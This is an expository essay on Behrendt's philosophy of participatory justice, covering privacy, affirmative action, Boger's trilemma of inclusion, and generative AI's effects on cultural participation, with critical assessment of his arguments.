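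The editors also ask what privacy is worth to society as well as to the individual, and whether new structures of power arise because technology companies and state agencies know so much more about citizens than citizens know about them. These questions shift the focus from seclusion to the relations between people and those who hold data on them. In the insurance case, one would then examine what the insurer can do with forty thousand boxes, as well as whether each driver clicked "agree".

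They also ask which values and ways of life privacy restricts. For example, the police long treated a husband's violence as a private matter and left his wife without help. More privacy is therefore not always better, even for people with little power.

Fifteen people, including the editors, contributed to the book. They include the sociologists Carsten Ochs and Jan-Felix Schrape and the legal scholars Johannes Eichenhofer and Christian Djeffal, so the book is unlikely to offer a single doctrine of privacy. Its questions lead towards the 2022 article, in which Behrendt and Loh examine how unequal power over data affects particular groups.

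### Affirmative action

In his 2025 article in *Phenomenology and Mind*, Behrendt discusses what institutions may do for such groups and defends affirmative action as a means against oppression. *Affirmative action and relational egalitarianism* quotes the philosopher Robert Fullinwider, who defines affirmative action as "positive steps" to increase the representation of women and minorities in areas that have historically excluded them, such as employment and education. Quotas are the most disputed example.

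Quotas are a test for any account of discrimination that refers to groups. A man who loses a post to an equally qualified woman because of a quota is disadvantaged because of his group. If that were enough for wrongful discrimination, the quota would be wrong for the same reason as the exclusion it is supposed to correct. Opponents call quotas reverse discrimination on these grounds.

Behrendt can use the idea of compounding to distinguish the old exclusion from the quota. The exclusion added to an existing injustice, whereas the quota works against one, and the man's rejection does not normally add to a history of men being kept out of such posts. This fits a defence that starts from oppression, since oppression concerns relations between groups over time rather than a single appointment. It also brings him close to relational egalitarianism again.

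The man still suffers a real loss. By Behrendt's 2017 standard, a rule of access must be justifiable to the people it excludes. Telling him that men have done well on the whole is not enough, since he may come from a poor family himself. A defender of the quota would have to show him that the oppression is real, that the quota reduces it and that milder means would not, and these are partly questions of fact.

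To spare migrant women the surcharge for night driving, an insurer would first have to find out which of its customers are migrant women. That would mean asking the cleaner for more personal information, which she already has good reason not to give.

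## Digital participation and generative AI: the 2025 textbook and the 2026 study

Behrendt returned to discrimination and privacy at the end of 2025 in the textbook *Ethik der Digitalisierung* (Behrendt 2025). He discusses the risks of discrimination from automated predictions and decisions, and the risks they pose to privacy and autonomy. He also asks whether artificial systems can act morally and bear responsibility, and what this means for society and politics.

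### *Ethik der Digitalisierung*

*Ethik der Digitalisierung* ("Ethics of Digitalisation") is a 300-page book published on 8 December 2025 by transcript and utb, a cooperative of academic publishers that specialises in textbooks. Behrendt wrote it as an accessible introduction for anyone interested in the subject, with an emphasis on applications. meinUnterricht, a platform for teachers, offers it in 21 units for philosophy classes from year 7 to year 13.

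According to the University of Münster's *Book Release and Presentation* (2025), Behrendt regards digital change as a social process that people shape and that depends heavily on their normative decisions. He therefore treats its problems as questions of participatory justice. If software sorts job applications, for example, it matters both how well the software predicts performance and whether it keeps some people out of working life. Privacy fits this approach less easily. A man whose health data have leaked may go on working, voting and singing in a choir as before, so it is not obvious what he can no longer take part in.

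The publisher's description raises the question of machine responsibility but does not give Behrendt's answer. The following year, in *Zugänge und Ausschlüsse* (Access and Exclusion), Behrendt (2026) wrote that platforms, algorithms and AI tools help to produce, select and judge culture, but that nobody can address them as responsible agents. His claim concerns present systems, and he does not argue there that no machine could ever be responsible.

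Two publications from 2024 lead up to the study. One is an issue of RphZ Rechtsphilosophie on participatory justice, *Volume 10 (2024), Issue 2*, which Behrendt edited with Joshua Moir. It applies the idea well beyond technology, with articles on constitutional change, participation rights in constitutional law and the religious neutrality of the state. Behrendt later drew on Wulf Loh's article in the issue, which is about generative AI and epistemic injustice (the wrong done to people as knowers). The other is Behrendt's chapter *Was ist digitale Teilhabe?* (What Is Digital Participation?), on the dangers of a digital divide. He cites it in the study to support the point that free content does not yet let everyone take part effectively.

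### From access to participation

*Zugänge und Ausschlüsse* grew out of the lecture that Behrendt gave in Münster on 15 December 2025, a few hours before he presented the textbook there. He begins by acknowledging that digitalisation lets people see a museum's collection online without paying for the journey, needing a lift in the building or keeping to opening hours. But he argues that access is necessary for cultural participation, not sufficient, because a person who can visit a digital museum does not yet take part in the practices that give its objects their meaning.

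Suppose a deaf poet composes in German Sign Language (the example is not Behrendt's). A literature festival streams all its readings for free, but without an interpreter. It accepts only written submissions, and its jury has never considered a signed poem. The poet has access to the festival's content but hardly takes part in literary life.

Behrendt again uses his four-place relation to describe such a case. The subject is the poet, and the object is literary life or a particular role in it, such as author or juror. He has widened the other two places since 2017. The rule has become the "modalities" of participation, which also include people's expectations, material resources and technical standards. The instance, formerly the community of participants, can now also be a platform operator or an algorithm.

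The wider notion of an instance suits the digital world, where a ranking system may determine whether anyone sees the poet's videos. But unlike the fitters in a factory, who can explain why they do not accept a newcomer, a ranking system cannot justify its results. It may therefore be impossible to hold the party that structures participation responsible.

### Equality of status

The three conditions of inclusion from 2017 (formal, informal and structural) help describe where participation fails, but not every failure is unjust. Behrendt takes his standard of justice from relational egalitarianism, citing Elizabeth Anderson, Samuel Scheffler and Nancy Fraser. An exclusion is unjust if it stops people from counting as equals or acting as equals. The distribution of money and opportunities matters only because it affects how people stand in relation to one another.

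This standard allows some hierarchy. Behrendt borrows the philosopher Niko Kolodny's idea of "tempering factors", which keep unequal roles compatible with equal standing. For example, a festival director can choose the programme without being the poets' superior in any general sense if her authority ends with the festival, she has to account for her choices and the poets can go elsewhere.

Behrendt distinguishes his view from the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which asks what people are actually able to do and be. He grants that Nussbaum takes social conditions into account. But he argues that two people could have the same capabilities even if others systematically give less weight to the contributions of one of them. A relational egalitarian will see this as a separate injustice, which a capability theorist need not do.

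The contrast is probably less sharp than this suggests. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes the ability to live with others as a person of equal worth, so she could say that the second person does lack a capability. Anderson, in the essay that Behrendt cites, describes equal citizenship partly in terms of capabilities. Behrendt and capability theorists still disagree about whether capabilities or equal standing is more basic. For Behrendt, capabilities matter to justice because they help people to stand as equals, while a capability theorist would count equal standing as one of the things people should be able to enjoy.

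Behrendt names three ways in which exclusion can violate equal status:

- **Marginalisation:** people are systematically cut off from central goods, opportunities or positions. The poet suffers this if no festival or publisher ever considers signed work.
- **Domination:** people can act only subject to someone else's will. If the poet depends on a video platform for her audience, its operator can take that audience away by changing the ranking rules. She is in its power even if it never does so.
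- **Essentialisation:** others tie people to supposed traits of their group, which limits their say over who they are. A festival does this to the poet if it invites her every year, but only to discuss deafness.

Marginalisation, domination and essentialisation can each occur without the others. Marginalisation limits a person's power to do things, while domination is the power others have over that person. Essentialisation is not primarily about either kind of power, since even a rich and influential person can suffer it. The category of domination also lets Behrendt treat privacy as a matter of participatory justice. A man whose data have leaked may still be able to do everything he did before, but strangers may now have power over him.

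### Boger's trilemma

A just practice would avoid all three wrongs. Behrendt explains why this is hard using the trilemma of inclusion, a theory that the German education researcher Mai-Anh Boger published in *Politiken der Inklusion* in 2019. Boger identifies three aims in the politics of inclusion, and Behrendt assigns each to one of the wrongs.

Normalisation counters marginalisation by opening the mainstream to people outside it. Empowerment counters domination by helping an oppressed group act and speak for itself, which means affirming its difference. Deconstruction counters essentialisation by showing that categories such as "deaf" and "hearing" are social constructions that people can change. Boger traces the aims to conflicting desires, an idea she takes from the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. Behrendt leaves the psychoanalysis aside and speaks of interests. The same poet may want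 to belong to the mainstream, to remain different and to be seen as an individual.

Behrendt argues that any two of these aims exclude the third:

- **Normalisation and empowerment exclude deconstruction.** Opening the mainstream presupposes that there is one, and a group can organise only if it is clear who belongs. Both aims rely on the fairly stable categories that deconstruction tries to dissolve.
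- **Empowerment and deconstruction exclude normalisation.** Groups organise in their own spaces while the idea of a common centre loses its hold. There is then nothing stable for outsiders to join.
- **Deconstruction and normalisation exclude empowerment.** If everybody belongs to a flexible mainstream and group labels no longer count, the people who suffer a particular disadvantage cannot organise against it as a group.

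He still sees hope for participatory justice, because the trilemma applies fully only if all three interests matter equally in every setting, which he thinks implausible. He would first ask which wrong occurs in a given place, and then whether it damages people's equal standing there or elsewhere. A school might concentrate on normalisation, while a deaf association concentrates on empowerment. Either choice would still set back the other aims, but different institutions may together form a society in which none of the three wrongs becomes permanent.

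### Archives and platforms

Behrendt finds each pair of aims in a different digital practice. Digital archives combine normalisation with deconstruction but lack empowerment. They open collections to everyone but take objects out of the settings that gave them meaning. If a state archive digitises the home films of a deaf club and files them under "hearing impairment", anyone can watch them, but the club has no say in the label.

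On social media and video platforms, by contrast, Behrendt sees empowerment and deconstruction without normalisation. The poet can build an audience of signers there while ignoring the usual judges of literature, who can also go on ignoring her. He expects many separate publics to form this way, with little effect on established institutions, and links this to echo chambers and polarisation.

### Generative AI

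Behrendt uses generative AI as his example of the remaining pair, normalisation and empowerment. With it, people with little training or education can now write texts, make pictures and formulate arguments. They gain more than access, because they actively take part in practices that used to be closed to them, and he calls this effect egalitarian. The systems also translate what users want to say into established forms, so users can join the cultural mainstream without learning its unwritten norms.

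Written German is the deaf poet's second language, and her grant applications have always sounded slightly wrong to juries. She now has a language model turn her notes into the prose juries expect, and she wins a grant. But the jury has not had to reconsider what a good application sounds like. If all applicants use the same tool, the norm may become stricter, because an unpolished application will stand out even more.

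Behrendt attributes this to how the systems learn. They depend on existing data, canons and dominant patterns, and statistically reproduce the categories found there. Things that are common in the training data seem normal and are easy to generate, while rare things stay invisible or come out distorted. An image generator asked for a poet giving a reading will probably draw someone speaking into a microphone. Behrendt calls the resulting wrong an "epistemic essentialisation" of cultural difference. A statistical regularity that comes to look like a norm is enough to produce it, even if nobody believes that poets speak by nature.

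He draws here on Loh's article and does not test any system himself. The argument is plausible as an account of what the systems produce by default. It is weaker as an account of what they can produce, because developers adjust models after initial training and users can ask for something unusual. The poet can ask for a picture of a signing poet and may well get a good one, though somebody who has never heard of signed poetry will not think to ask.

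Behrendt's use of "empowerment" is a bigger difficulty, because in the trilemma it means that an oppressed group gains the power to act together, while in most of what he describes, generative AI helps individuals. The grant helps the poet, but it gives deaf writers no more influence over juries, and the poet now depends on a company that can change the model or its price. "Capability" would describe her gain rather well, though Behrendt has set the capability approach aside. Generative AI might therefore offer normalisation with only a little empowerment.

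He considers another objection, that generative AI does unsettle categories because it mixes cultural forms and makes authorship unclear. He replies that even if this is true, the trilemma only reappears elsewhere, since less stable categories would create new tensions with normalisation and with the integration that enables people to act. He takes this to confirm his thesis.

The reply is too easy, because if both a lack of deconstruction and a good deal of it support the trilemma, it is hard to see what could count against it. Behrendt himself begins his discussion by saying that AI tools call established ideas of authorship, creativity and expertise into question. To defend the claim that the third aim is excluded, he would have to show that normalisation or empowerment declines as these ideas become less settled.

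Behrendt also contrasts his view with the philosopher Carissa Véliz's. In *Privacy Is Power* (2020), she argued that personal data give companies and states power over people, which they can use for surveillance and manipulation. He agrees that they have this power but thinks the same technologies also give people power to do things. He calls the tension between the two a central reason for the trilemma. This tension fits the situation of the poet on the video platform, who gains an audience while the platform gains power over her. It does not explain his account of generative AI, where the wrong he stresses is essentialisation, which by his own definition is not mainly about either kind of power.

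### A conceptual exclusion or a matter of degree

According to Behrendt, the aims exclude one another because each presupposes conditions that are conceptually incompatible with at least one of the other two, and not just because of unfavourable circumstances. Taken strictly, this claim is too strong. It requires at least two of the three possible pairs to be incompatible, because a single incompatible pair would leave the third aim without a conflict. At most one pair could then occur together. Yet Behrendt finds all three pairs in practice, in archives, on platforms and in generative AI.

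If normalisation needs a stable mainstream and deconstruction dissolves it, the two conflict whether or not anyone is pursuing empowerment. His reasons would therefore be inconsistent with replying that any two of the aims are compatible and only all three together are not.

The difficulty disappears if the aims come in degrees. An archive can open its collection a good deal and loosen some old categories without doing either completely. Much of Behrendt's wording supports this reading. When he goes through the pairs, he says that the possibility of deconstruction becomes limited and that the basis of normalisation becomes weaker. The English abstract of *Zugänge und Ausschlüsse* likewise refers to aims that "cannot be fully realized at the same time". It is a conceptual truth that nobody can completely dissolve a category and also organise people under it, but few institutions try to do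 either completely.

The festival, for instance, could open its main stage to signed poetry, give a deaf association two of the five jury seats, and put on an exhibition about how the meaning of "deaf" has changed. It would then pursue all three aims at once. The aims would still conflict somewhat, since the reserved seats rely on the category that the exhibition questions. The festival would have to find out how much this matters.

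On this reading, the trilemma is a set of trade-offs. Behrendt denies that it is merely a problem of weighing competing aims, but he recommends weighing them in context, so his practical advice still holds. But a designer can no longer excuse neglecting one aim by saying that the other two ruled it out. Some improvements may require only small trade-offs. For example, the archive could let the deaf club add its own description to the films while keeping the standard catalogue entry.

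### Three principles drawn from art

Behrendt himself recommends parallel descriptions of this kind. He draws the idea from art because disputes about meaning, value and membership are part of artistic practice. He acknowledges that art can be elitist and shut people out, but thinks it has developed ways of living with unresolved conflicts. Even baroque music, with its strict rules of composition and performance, leaves open how musicians should continue the tradition.

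He derives the principle of open forms from the open form of art. By this principle, digital systems should allow several ways of using them and not automatically treat a departure from the usual way as an error. The aim is normalisation without pressure to conform. A festival that follows the principle would accept a video as readily as a text file.

Behrendt bases the second principle, shared authorship and responsibility, on the observation that artists, critics, institutions and audiences produce the meaning of a work together. He argues that digital services should show who contributed what, including how algorithms selected and weighted the material. Digital tools influence culture but cannot themselves be responsible, and neither users nor individual developers can carry the responsibility alone. Institutions should therefore answer for platform rules, moderation and training data.

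He adds that empowerment in art does not depend on stable group identities. This makes the principle more attractive but undermines part of the trilemma, because he had argued that deconstruction and normalisation exclude empowerment on the grounds that empowerment needs such identities.

Under the third principle, institutionalised ambiguity, digital services should leave some questions of meaning open. Behrendt suggests using parallel classifications and having AI systems present several plausible results instead of a single "optimal" one. Asked for a poet, an image generator might then show one who speaks, one who signs and one who reads from a braille page.

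The principles can conflict. In Behrendt's example, anonymous participation makes it easier to join in but harder to hold anyone responsible for a contribution. He offers no formula for such cases and relies on judgement, which those affected must be able to challenge.

The comparison with art is least helpful where somebody has to decide. Behrendt notes that politics, law and science usually need binding decisions, whereas art can succeed without resolving its conflicts. Much of digital culture resembles law in this respect. A moderator has to delete a video or leave it up, and a jury with one grant has to choose among several plausible winners. Behrendt holds that software may assist with such decisions but must not take over responsibility for the judgement. If the jury uses a program to rank the applications, the jurors still owe a rejected poet their own reasons.
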